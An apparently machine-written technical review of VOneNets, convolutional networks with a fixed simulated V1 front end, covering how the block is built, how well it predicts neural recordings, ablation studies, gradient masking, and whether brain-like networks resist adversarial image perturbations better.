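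Image resolution limits how faithful the filters can be. The network's input covers 8 degrees with 224 pixels, or 28 pixels per degree. The researchers therefore left out frequencies above 5.6 cycles per degree, where a cycle takes up fewer than 5 pixels. A cycle at 0.5 cycles per degree takes up 56 pixels, but each filter is only 25 pixels wide, so the coarsest filters contain less than half a cycle. The VOneBlock's filters are still much wider than ResNet50's first filters, which are 7 pixels wide, and they vary far more in size and frequency.

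The block has 512 channels, each with its own filter settings. Each filter reads only one of the image's three colour channels and moves across it in steps of four pixels, which gives a map of 56 by 56 positions. The researchers chose 512 channels as a compromise. When they tried between 64 and 1,024, accuracy on clean images rose with the number of channels, but accuracy under white-box attack was highest with 64 or 128.

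### Simple cells, complex cells and noise

Half of the channels, 256, imitate simple cells. If the filter's weighted sum is s, the response is s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The other 256 imitate complex cells, and each of them uses two filters that are identical except that their phases differ by 90 degrees. Such a pair is called a quadrature pair. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* treats the two filters as the real and imaginary parts of a single complex-valued function, one with a cosine and the other with a sine. If their sums are a and b, the complex cell's response is

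c = √(a² + b²) / √2

The quantity a² + b² is called the energy of the pair. When stripes move across the receptive field, one sum shrinks as the other grows, so the energy stays roughly constant. This gives the same tolerance to position that Hubel and Wiesel explained by combining several simple cells.

A toy example is a filter one pixel high and five wide, with stripes that repeat every four pixels and a σ₁ of one pixel. Without the constant at the front of the formula, the filter with phase 0 has the weights −0.14, 0, 1, 0 and −0.14. Its partner, with phase 90 degrees, has the weights 0, 0.61, 0, −0.61 and 0. VOneNets rescale pixel values so that black is −1, mid-grey is 0 and white is 1. The table shows how both kinds of cell, using this same pair of filters, respond as a striped patch moves to the right.

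| Position of stripes | Pixel values | a | b | Simple cell | Complex cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| One pixel to the right | 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two pixels to the right | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | −1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The simple cell responds only when the white stripe is at the centre of its field, while the complex cell responds almost equally at all three positions.

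In many older models, simple cells only provide input to complex cells. The VOneBlock passes the responses of both cell types to the next layer, because most connections from V1 to V2 are now known to come from simple cells.

The last stage adds noise. In awake monkeys, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count over repeated showings of a picture is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The block reproduces this with

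noisy response = R + √R · z

where R is the average response in spikes and z is a new random number for every unit, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A true Poisson count would jump between whole numbers, and an attacker could not calculate useful gradients through it. Dapello and colleagues used this smooth approximation so that gradients would still pass through the block and attacks on it would be a fair test.

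The relative size of the noise depends on the scale of the block's responses. When the variance equals the mean, the noise is large relative to the signal for a neuron that fires 0.3 spikes on average and small for one that fires 30. The researchers therefore rescale the responses before adding noise, so that their average matches the 0.324 spikes that V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds when a picture is shown, with a baseline of 0.073 spikes when none is shown. At a mean of 0.324 the standard deviation is 0.57, so the noise in a typical unit is larger than its signal. The researchers then reverse the rescaling to return the values to a range that the rest of the network can easily learn from.

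If the rescaling multiplies the simple cell's first response, 1.28, by 0.5 and adds 0.07, the average is 0.71 spikes and the standard deviation is 0.84. If z is −0.5, the noisy count is 0.29, and reversing the rescaling gives 0.44. If z is 1 the next time the network processes the same patch, the count is 1.55 and the result is 2.96. With z at −1, the count would be negative, which is a flaw of the approximation. The noise stays on after training, so a VOneNet processes the same picture differently each time.

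### The trained part of the network

The VOneBlock outputs 512 channels, but ResNet50's second block takes 64. A transition layer between them, a 1 × 1 convolution, reduces the number of channels. At each of the 56 by 56 positions, it computes 64 weighted sums of the 512 responses at that position. The network learns all 512 × 64 = 32,768 weights.

In the toy example, suppose noise has changed the simple cell's response to 0.44 and the complex cell's to 1.49, and the transition layer has learned weights of 0.6 and 0.3 for them. One of the layer's sums is then 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 1.49 = 0.71. A real sum has 510 more terms, and some of the noise can cancel when so many responses are combined.

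Although the simulated V1 is fixed, training still determines how much each of its channels counts, because the transition layer can make a channel almost irrelevant by giving it weights close to zero. Barbulescu and colleagues found that these weights depend largely on the type of filter. In networks trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, filters with similar frequencies and sizes received similar weights in the biological and uniform blocks (a correlation of 0.75), although the two blocks contained these filters in very different proportions.

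Everything after the transition layer is an ordinary ResNet50. Dapello and colleagues trained it from the start with the VOneBlock in place, using clean labelled photographs and no adversarial images. A VOneResNet50 therefore differs from a plain ResNet50 in its later layers as well as its first block, because the later layers adapted to the simulated V1 and its noise during training.

### How well the block predicts V1

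On the standard recordings of 102 neurons, the VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance after correction for noise. Dapello and colleagues found that this was more than any network they tested with standard ImageNet training, and in the middle of the range for three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50.

The result seemed to contradict a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues, in which a trained network predicted V1 responses slightly better than a set of Gabor filters did. The choice of filters probably explains the difference. With the Gabor parameters from the 2019 study, explained variance on the 102 neurons fell to 0.296.

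Filters of this general kind still do well on these recordings. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, tested a hand-built set of filters with four orientations and five scales, followed by simple-cell and complex-cell steps. This model clearly outperformed every trained network in their comparison, including an adversarially trained one. Ordinary training on ImageNet improved only modestly on random weights. All the trained networks were versions of AlexNet, so a different design might still learn a better V1.

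A score of 0.375 leaves more than 60 percent of the explainable variance unexplained. The filters in the VOneBlock roughly match the statistics of V1 neurons, but none represents a particular recorded neuron. The VOneBlock was not designed to compete with models fitted directly to V1 recordings.

Another Brain-Score test suits such a model better because it needs no regression. Researchers show the network gratings and textures, as they would when recording from an animal, and measure 22 properties of its units, such as the frequency each one prefers. They compare the distribution of each property with the one measured in V1. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) reports an average score of 0.754 for a slightly modified VOneResNet50 and 0.637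 for ResNet50.

Some of this advantage was built in, because the VOneNet's designers drew its preferred frequencies from V1 measurements. It scored 0.961 for preferred frequency, against 0.551 for ResNet50. Its higher score for how responses differ between textures and matched noise (0.919 against 0.792) is better evidence, since nobody had set that property by hand. The VOneNet did worse than ResNet50 on some measures of how sharply units are tuned to orientation.

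### What the block leaves out

The VOneNet also did no better than ResNet50 on surround modulation, scoring 0.373 against 0.389. Many V1 neurons respond less to a grating when it extends beyond their receptive field. A Gabor filter followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot reproduce this, because light outside the filter has no effect on its output.

Neuroscientists often explain such effects by divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the activity of neighbouring neurons. Dapello and colleagues mention it as one feature that a better VOneBlock could include. The block also has no connections between its units and receives no feedback from later layers. It computes one response per picture, whereas a real neuron's firing changes over tens of milliseconds.

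The VOneBlock also leaves out the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to V1, so its Gabor filters work directly on pixel values. Piper and colleagues placed a fixed simulation of these earlier stages in front of it. The added block first expresses each pixel relative to the average brightness of the image. Its filters then subtract the light in a ring from the light at the ring's centre, and some of them compare red with green or blue with yellow. The block then divides the filter responses by the local contrast and adds its own noise.

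With this addition, the score for surround modulation rose to 0.614 and the average over all properties to 0.826. But the variance explained in the 102 neurons fell slightly, from 0.375 to 0.364. The regression test is barely sensitive to surround modulation, which the other test shows to be missing, perhaps because the regression test's images of textures and noise were not designed to measure surround effects.

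### Accuracy in 2020 and at larger attack sizes

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with a plain ResNet50 and two versions of ResNet50 that other researchers had trained to be robust. One version was adversarially trained with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The other was trained on images with specially computed noise and images with altered textures. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

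| Network | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50, noise and altered textures | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |

VOneResNet50 performed nearly as well under attack as the adversarially trained network, and it lost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, compared with 13.2 for the adversarially trained network. It also avoided the extra computation that adversarial training requires. The VOneBlock made AlexNet and CORnet-S more robust to attack as well.

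The attacks changed the images very little. The white-box figure is an average over six versions of PGD, with two limits for each of three ways of measuring the change: 1/1020 and 1/255 for L-infinity, 0.15 and 0.6 for L2, and 40 and 160 for L1, the sum of all the absolute changes. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The researchers chose the weaker limits because they separated standard networks from one another, while the stronger ones reduced nearly all of those networks to chance.

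The average also combines very different results. VOneResNet50 classified 61.9 percent of images correctly at 1/1020 but only 30.3 percent at 1/255.

Piper and colleagues retrained the network and tested it on a wider range of perturbation sizes. Their VOneResNet50 reached 30.4 percent accuracy at 1/255, almost exactly the 2020 figure, while a plain ResNet50 reached 0.4 percent. At 4/255, the size used in the adversarial training, VOneResNet50 fell to 1.2 percent, and at 16/255 it got every image wrong. Across twelve attacks that included these larger sizes, the adversarially trained network averaged 31.3 percent and VOneResNet50 26.1 percent. The near-tie of 2020 therefore holds only for very small perturbations.

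The corruptions come from a public test set with 15 types, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They are not computed to fool a network. VOneResNet50 gained 1.2 points on average, but the change varied widely between types. Its accuracy rose from 47.0 to 63.3 percent on coarsely pixelated pictures, but fell from 43.6 to 30.1 percent on pictures with fog and from 38.8 to 28.5 percent on pictures with reduced contrast.

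Fog and low contrast make neighbouring pixels more alike, so the filters respond more weakly and the block's noise is more likely to drown out their responses. The noise seems to be the main cause, because a version of the network without noise recovered most of the loss in fog and nearly all of it at low contrast.

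## Where the robustness of V1 front ends comes from

The noise that lowers a VOneNet's accuracy on foggy images also provides most of its resistance to adversarial attacks. Dapello and colleagues found this by making six variants of the VOneBlock, each with one part removed or altered. They trained a new VOneResNet50 around each variant and repeated the tests they had run on the intact network.

### Removing one component at a time

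The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the intact VOneResNet50.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Simple cells in place of complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Complex cells in place of simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
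| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter settings drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, accuracy under attack falls to about 20.5 percent, only four percentage points above a plain ResNet50, so the Gabor filters and the two cell types alone provide little protection against attacks.

The smaller losses are harder to interpret. Removing the high-frequency filters lowered accuracy by 3.8 points under attack but by even more on clean images, so the network may just have become worse at recognising things in general. Removing complex cells slightly improved clean accuracy, so the loss under attack is stronger evidence that these cells contribute to robustness. That loss came mostly from the stronger attacks, with a drop of 7.9 points at 1/255 and 1.9 at 1/1020.

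The last row matters most for the idea that resembling V1 protects a network. The filters model macaque V1 in particular because their orientations, frequencies and sizes follow measured distributions. Drawing these settings uniformly from the same ranges instead made no detectable difference under attack, since the change of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Barbulescu and colleagues appear to contradict this by claiming that matching V1's neuronal representations is necessary for robustness. But they tested corruptions such as blur and snow, not adversarial attacks, and they removed the noise from both networks. On corrupted images, the network with the measured distributions was 7.85 percent more accurate than a plain ResNet18, in relative terms. The uniform version was 8.72 percent less accurate than the network with the measured distributions, which made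 it about as accurate as the plain ResNet18. Dapello and colleagues also found that uniform settings reduced accuracy on corrupted images, though by less. So the measured distributions seem to help with image corruptions, but there is no sign that they help against adversarial attacks.

### Noise and filters together

Noise doesn't account for the whole gain either. Dapello and colleagues added the same noise, with the same rescaling, to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50. Noise raised the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images by about 15 points in the VOneBlock, but by less than half as much in the ordinary block. The combined effect of the V1 filters and the noise is therefore larger than the sum of their separate effects.

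Noise could protect a network by disrupting the attack itself, or by changing what the later layers learn in training. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a VOneResNet50 with noise, then switched the noise off during the attack. More than half of the gain in robustness remained, so most of the benefit must come from training, when the later layers learn to give the right answer despite noisy input.

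Where the noise enters also matters. The ResNet50 trained on images with specially computed noise was barely more accurate under attack than the plain ResNet50.

The VOneBlock explains about the same share of the variance in V1 responses with or without its noise, but the two versions differ by 30 points under attack. The V1 scores are similar because the test uses each neuron's average response, which leaves out most of the variability that the noise imitates. This kind of score therefore cannot be used to identify the noise as the component that contributes most to a VOneNet's robustness.

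Later experiments suggest that the noise does not have to resemble V1 noise. This weakens the possible reply that variability is a real property of V1 and the score merely overlooks it.

### How noise hides a perturbation

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect of noise geometrically. The responses of all the units in a layer define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Because of the noise, the same image gives a different point on each pass, and many passes produce a cloud of points. Perturbed versions of the image produce another cloud. If the two clouds overlap, the later layers cannot distinguish the perturbed image from the original, so the attack has no effect.

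Suppose an attack shifts 1,000 units in a harmful direction by 0.01 each, and each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, as in the average unit of the VOneBlock. The sum of the responses shifts by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the noise in the sum, 0.57 × √1,000, or about 18. If the attack shifts each unit by 0.05 instead, the sum shifts by 50, which is well above the noise. This is why a VOneNet's protection fades so quickly as attacks get larger.

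The 2021 team measured the overlap by training a linear classifier to separate the two clouds of a single image. The classifier made more mistakes when the perturbation was smaller, as the account predicts. The team also varied the noise in small networks trained on CIFAR10. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, because the clouds of images from different categories also began to overlap. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

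An adversarially trained network is robust for a different reason, which is that it keeps the cloud of perturbed versions of an image at about the same width from layer to layer. In a VOneNet the cloud widens, as it does in a plain ResNet50, and the network is protected only because the clean image has a wide cloud too. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) found a second difference, in the path that a network's responses follow as the input gradually changes. Adversarial training makes these paths straighter in later layers, whereas in VOneNets built on CORnet they become more curved after the V1 layer.

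Noise also protected a network that the 2021 team trained to recognise 793 spoken words. The network's first stage simulated the inner ear, and the team added noise after that stage. At the best noise level, the network was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one. The team found that level by trial because they had no neural recordings to guide them. In the visual networks, noise of the same strength in every unit protected about as well as noise that grew with the unit's response. The amount of noise evidently matters more than whether it follows the pattern found in V1.

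### Gradient masking

Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations exist but the network's gradients don't help find them. The attack fails and accuracy stays high, but a better attack would succeed.

Random noise can cause this because the attacker calculates the gradient for one draw of the noise and the network then uses another. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.1, so raising the pixel would increase the loss, but noise gives the calculated gradient a standard deviation of 1. A single calculation gives the right sign only 54 percent of the time, so the attack often moves the pixel the wrong way. Averaging 10 calculations raises this to 62 percent, and averaging 100 to 84 percent.

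Gradient masking can occur without noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a front end that is unrelated to V1 and fully differentiable, so an attacker can calculate gradients through it. A combination of gradient attacks reduced the accuracy of one such network only from 95.2 to 92.4 percent. An attack that bypassed the front end when calculating gradients reduced the accuracy of all these networks to nearly zero.

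Dapello and colleagues took several precautions against this danger. They averaged ten gradient calculations at every step of PGD, which lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy at 1/255 from 36.4 to 30.3 percent, so a simple attack would have overestimated its robustness. With 128 calculations per step and a better step size, accuracy fell to 26.0 percent on a sample of 500 images, on which a plain ResNet50 scored 0.8 percent. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only another half point.

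They also made the attacks larger until accuracy reached 0 percent. If the gradients had been useless, even large attacks would probably have failed on some images. This control rules out complete gradient masking, but some masking could remain for smaller attacks. The network with its noise switched off provides better evidence on smaller attacks, because its gradients aren't random. The researchers attacked it with a second method, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. The results were nearly identical to those of PGD.

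### The networks that AutoAttack could not test

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, questioned the robustness of VOneNets. They compared networks from the Brain-Score library using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three of these use gradients, and the fourth, Square, needs only the network's outputs. AutoAttack would not run on any of the library's seven VOne networks, so they excluded them all. They attributed the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggested that earlier studies might have overestimated these networks' robustness.

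The exclusion is weak evidence for that suggestion. An attack that doesn't run gives no accuracy figure, and attacks on networks with masked gradients usually do run but fail, as in the 2024 case. Hoak and colleagues had good reason to want more than PGD, but they found an incompatibility between the networks and their software, which could have a cause other than masking.

AutoAttack can run on a VOneBlock. Su and Kempe (2023) had already run it on one in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, using its version for randomised networks, which averages gradients. They also used PGD with ten gradient calculations per step. Their networks classified CIFAR10's small photographs and had only three convolutional layers, the first of which was replaced by the VOneBlock in some networks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which is the usual limit for CIFAR10 and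 eight times the larger L-infinity limit that Dapello and colleagues had used.

| First layer | Noise | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | V1-like | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneBlock | none | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Fixed random filters | V1-like | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Wavelets | constant, standard deviation 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | none | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

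Robustness should be judged by the strongest attack. By that standard, the VOneBlock with noise retains at most 9.5 percent accuracy and the adversarially trained network at most 26.2 percent. AutoAttack alone would make the VOneBlock seem slightly more robust than adversarial training, but PGD found successful perturbations for many images on which AutoAttack had failed. AutoAttack was not run on the seven excluded networks, and a good score would not have shown that they were robust, because AutoAttack can be the weaker test on noisy networks.

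Su and Kempe conclude that the robustness of the VOneBlock is small but real. Their results support the 2020 finding that noise and filters work together, since noise with random filters left almost no accuracy under PGD. Su and Kempe used a much smaller network, smaller images and a single, much larger attack size, so their results do not show how VOneResNet50 would perform against the randomised version of AutoAttack at 1/255.

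The wavelet network poses a different problem for the V1 explanation. Its first stage, a scattering transform, applies fixed wave-like filters at several scales and averages the strength of their responses over small regions. Nobody fitted it to neural data, yet it was more than twice as accurate as the VOneBlock under PGD and similarly accurate on clean images. Its filters resemble Gabor filters, so the general form of V1 filters may still be useful, but the particular values measured in macaques are evidently not required.

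Su and Kempe also report that the VOneBlock needs V1-like noise, because constant noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.35 left it with almost no accuracy under PGD. However, they did not make the two kinds of noise equally strong. With their settings, the standard deviation of the V1-like noise for a response z is

√(0.35z + 0.07) / 0.35

This gives 0.76 for a response of 0 and 1.85 for a response of 1. Even at its weakest, the V1-like noise was more than twice as strong as the strongest constant noise they tried. This difference in strength could explain their result, and would also explain why the 2021 study, which matched the average strength, found little difference between the two kinds of noise.

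### Retina and LGN front ends

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) tested a simulated retina and LGN with and without a VOneBlock behind them. They used no noise and tested only corruptions, on a small version of ImageNet. Compared with a plain ResNet18, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 10.3 percent with the VOneBlock alone, 12.7 percent with the retina and LGN block alone, and 18.1 percent with both. With VGG16, the gains were 2.8, 13.7 and 20.7 percent. The benefit of the VOneBlock therefore depends heavily on the network behind it.

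In 2025, Piper and colleagues tested a revised version against attacks, this time using full-size ImageNet images and noise in both blocks. Their combined network, EVResNet50, reached 38.8 percent accuracy at an attack strength of 1/255, about eight points higher than VOneResNet50. They too ran controls for gradient masking.

They then removed parts of the combined front end and measured average accuracy under six weak attacks, using the same two attack sizes per norm as in 2020. The intact EVResNet50 scored 53.8 percent. Without the VOneBlock it scored 51.8 percent, slightly more than VOneResNet50's 50.5 percent. A noisy simulation of the retina and LGN can therefore give about as much protection as a noisy simulation of V1.

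Removing the noise from the retina and LGN block had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 48.5 percent even though the researchers increased the noise in the VOneBlock to compensate. One possible reason is that noise added before the V1 filters reaches many V1 units at once, because neighbouring filters overlap. Unlike independent noise, this shared noise doesn't cancel when the network sums the responses of many units, so it can hide a larger perturbation.

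Removing the simulated P cells, which carry fine detail and colour, caused the largest loss. Accuracy under attack fell to 46.7 percent, but clean accuracy also dropped by almost ten points, so much of this loss reflects missing information about the picture.

Two newer studies model other features of early vision. Mohammed (2025) added surround modulation, which the original VOneBlock lacks, and reported higher accuracy than all the comparison networks under PGD and a second type of attack on a 100-category version of ImageNet. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) simulates the electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina and places this filter in front of three standard networks. It describes a setup in which error signals do not travel back through the filter, because the cortex sends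 no such signals to the retina. A white-box attacker can still calculate gradients through the filter, though the setup may be good biology, and the 2024 masking case shows that an attack that handles a front end badly can give very misleading results.

Networks can also become more robust by imitating a property of V1 without noise or a fixed front end. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) started from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The neurons' joint activity varies most along one dimension and less along each subsequent one, with the variance along the nth dimension roughly proportional to 1/n. Nassar and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty for departing from this pattern. A network with one hidden layer became significantly more robust to PGD, although it had seen no adversarial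 images in training. The effect fell far short of the best defences of the time, and digits are an easy test. But it shows that properties of V1 other than noise could matter, even though noise is important in VOneNets.

### Comparison with current adversarial training

None of these front ends makes a network nearly as robust as adversarial training does at the attack sizes now in common use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four strong adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack at 4/255. The table shows them alongside the networks that Piper and colleagues tested with PGD at the same size.

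| Network | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 0.2 |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9 | 1.2 |
| EVResNet50 | 70.4 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The difference in attacks does not explain the gap, because the adversarially trained networks do slightly better under PGD than under AutoAttack. Size explains some of the differences among these networks. Swin-L, a transformer, has nearly 200 million weights, more than four times as many as ResNet-101.

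The fairest comparison is with ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family as ResNet50. In 2020, VOneResNet50 was about nine points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ResNet50. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 now comes within two points of VOneResNet50, whose main remaining advantage is that it takes less computation to train.

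## Whether networks that fit the brain better are also more robust

Dapello and colleagues designed VOneNets after comparing 30 existing networks. They measured how much of the variance in the standard recordings of 102 V1 neurons each network explained, and how accurate it remained under the weaker versions of the white-box attacks they later used on VOneNets. Networks that explained more of the variance usually kept more of their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two scores.

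Three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 account for part of this figure. The attacks hardly affected them, and they explained more V1 variance than any other network. Without them the correlation was 0.73, so V1 fit accounted for 53 percent of the variation in robustness instead of 72 percent. The correlation rose to 0.94 when Dapello and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images, so general skill at recognition does not explain the relation.

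The correlation was still 0.82 when the attacks were four times as large. But those attacks left the ordinary networks with similarly low accuracy, so the result probably reflects the gap between the three adversarially trained networks and the rest. The 27 ordinary networks also came from only about eight design families, so they provide fewer than 27 independent pieces of evidence.

Other recordings from macaque V1 support the link. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* also offers a possible reason for it. Theory suggests that small image changes affect a population of neurons less if the variance of its responses falls off across successive principal components at least as fast as 1/n, the pattern found in mice. Macaque V1 neurons also meet this condition.

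### A larger comparison with weaker correlations

Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks using AutoAttack with L-infinity limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They divided 106 Brain-Score benchmarks into neural, behavioural and engineering groups. The engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures. The average neural score explained at most 13 percent of the variance in accuracy under attack, the behavioural average 7.1 percent, and the engineering average up to 27 percent. These figures exclude VOneNets, on which AutoAttack would not run.

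Explaining 13 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, far below the 0.85 found in 2020. Much of the drop is probably due to averaging, because the neural average combines weakly related benchmarks for several brain areas. Two of the benchmarks, based on Freeman's recordings from V1 and V2, correlated strongly and positively with robustness even at the largest attack size. The V1 benchmark uses the same recordings as the 2020 comparison, so the larger study partly confirms the earlier one.

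In January 2026, Hoak and colleagues published a second version with 144 networks and 105 benchmarks. The table shows what percentage of the variance in accuracy under attack each average explained.

| Benchmarks averaged | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

None of the relations at an attack size of 1/255 is statistically significant. Among the individual neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT correlated most strongly with robustness at the smaller attack sizes, and the V2 texture benchmark did at 1/255. Benchmarks based on human brain scans mostly had negative correlations. The colour scale on the chart of these correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so unless it cuts off higher values, no single benchmark accounts for more than about 16 percent of the variation in the networks' ranks.

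The first version also describes the six benchmarks with the strongest correlations as measures of selectivity for texture, but several of them measure how often a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. The second version correctly describes these as measures of a bias towards shape. Freeman's recordings involve textures only as the pictures that the monkeys saw, and a network can predict the neurons' responses to them without relying on texture to recognise objects.

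### Training networks to match the brain

A correlation among existing networks cannot show that matching the brain makes a network robust, because a third property could cause both. A better test is to train networks to match the brain and see whether they become more robust. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) mentions a study in which training networks to match monkey IT made them more robust to adversarial attacks and more similar to people in their behaviour.

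Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment with human brain scans in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*. They trained each network to classify ImageNet photographs and to make the activity of its second-to-last layer resemble that of one area of the human ventral stream. Across the seven areas tested, networks trained to match later areas were more robust to PGD than those trained to match V1. Control networks trained to match random noise, or brain responses to the wrong pictures, were less robust than the networks with real targets, so the gain depended on the content of the brain responses and not merely on having an extra goal.

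The smaller gain from V1 is not evidence against VOneNets, which simulate V1 at the front of the network. This experiment imposed V1 activity on a layer just before the output, where a description of local edges is probably of little use.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether the gain in robustness arises because matching the brain changes which spatial frequencies networks rely on. They assessed this reliance by analysing the perturbations that fooled each network. The gain had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on a middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.

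They next trained networks directly to rely on these bands, by replacing 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures with versions whose structure was scrambled outside the chosen band. Emphasising the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Emphasising low frequencies improved robustness slightly, even though it changed the networks' reliance on frequencies much more than matching the brain had. So a property can have a correlation of 0.98 with robustness without producing it, and the correlation of 0.85 between V1 fit and robustness may not be causal either.

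Networks can also fit the brain equally well and differ greatly in robustness. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*. They used 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 to predict human brain scans from areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The networks predicted the scans about equally well. The researchers then attacked the encoding models by searching for a small perturbation δ that would change the predicted response as much as possible:

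sensitivity = maximum over permitted δ of | predicted response to x − predicted response to x + δ |

Perturbations that were too small for people to notice in a pilot test drastically changed the standard networks' predictions. For one photograph of a face, the predicted response of the face area moved well outside the expected range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The adversarially trained networks were much more stable. Fitting a network to brain data therefore does not remove its weaknesses. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan people looking at the perturbed pictures, so they only assumed that the real responses would stay nearly the same.

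### Decision variable correlation

A regression score rises when a network shares any feature with the neurons, even one that does not help tell objects apart. Qian and colleagues wanted to compare only the information that separates categories. They applied their measure, decision variable correlation (DVC), to responses to the standard IT pictures, recorded from 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two macaques.

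To compare how a monkey and a network distinguish cars from planes, for example, the researchers first reduce the monkey's neural activity to the 25 dimensions along which it varies most. They then find the direction in this space that best separates the car pictures from the plane pictures. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the activity indicates one category over the other. They do the same for the network's second-to-last layer and correlate the two sets of decision variables.

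The correlation between monkey and network is calculated separately for the pictures of each category. Otherwise any two accurate systems would seem similar because both separate cars from planes. Suppose three car pictures have the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3 for a monkey and 1.8, 0.4 and 1.1 for a network, where positive values mean "car". Both classify all three pictures correctly, but the correlation is only 0.59 because they disagree about whether the second or third picture is more clearly a car.

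A recording samples only a few neurons, so the decision variables contain noise. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split the neurons or units of each system into two halves and calculate a decision variable from each half. With A1 and A2 for the halves of one system, B1 and B2 for those of the other, and ρ for a correlation, the formula is

DVC = r_cross / r_self

r_cross = [ ρ(A1, B1) · ρ(A1, B2) · ρ(A2, B1) · ρ(A2, B2) ]^(1/4)

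r_self = [ ρ(A1, A2) · ρ(B1, B2) ]^(1/2)

If all four correlations between the systems are 0.3, and the halves correlate at 0.6 within the monkey and 0.8 within the network, then r_self is 0.69 and the DVC is 0.43. The final score is the average over all pairs of categories.

| Systems compared | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks with standard ImageNet training | 0.29 |
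| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks and one another | 0.69 |

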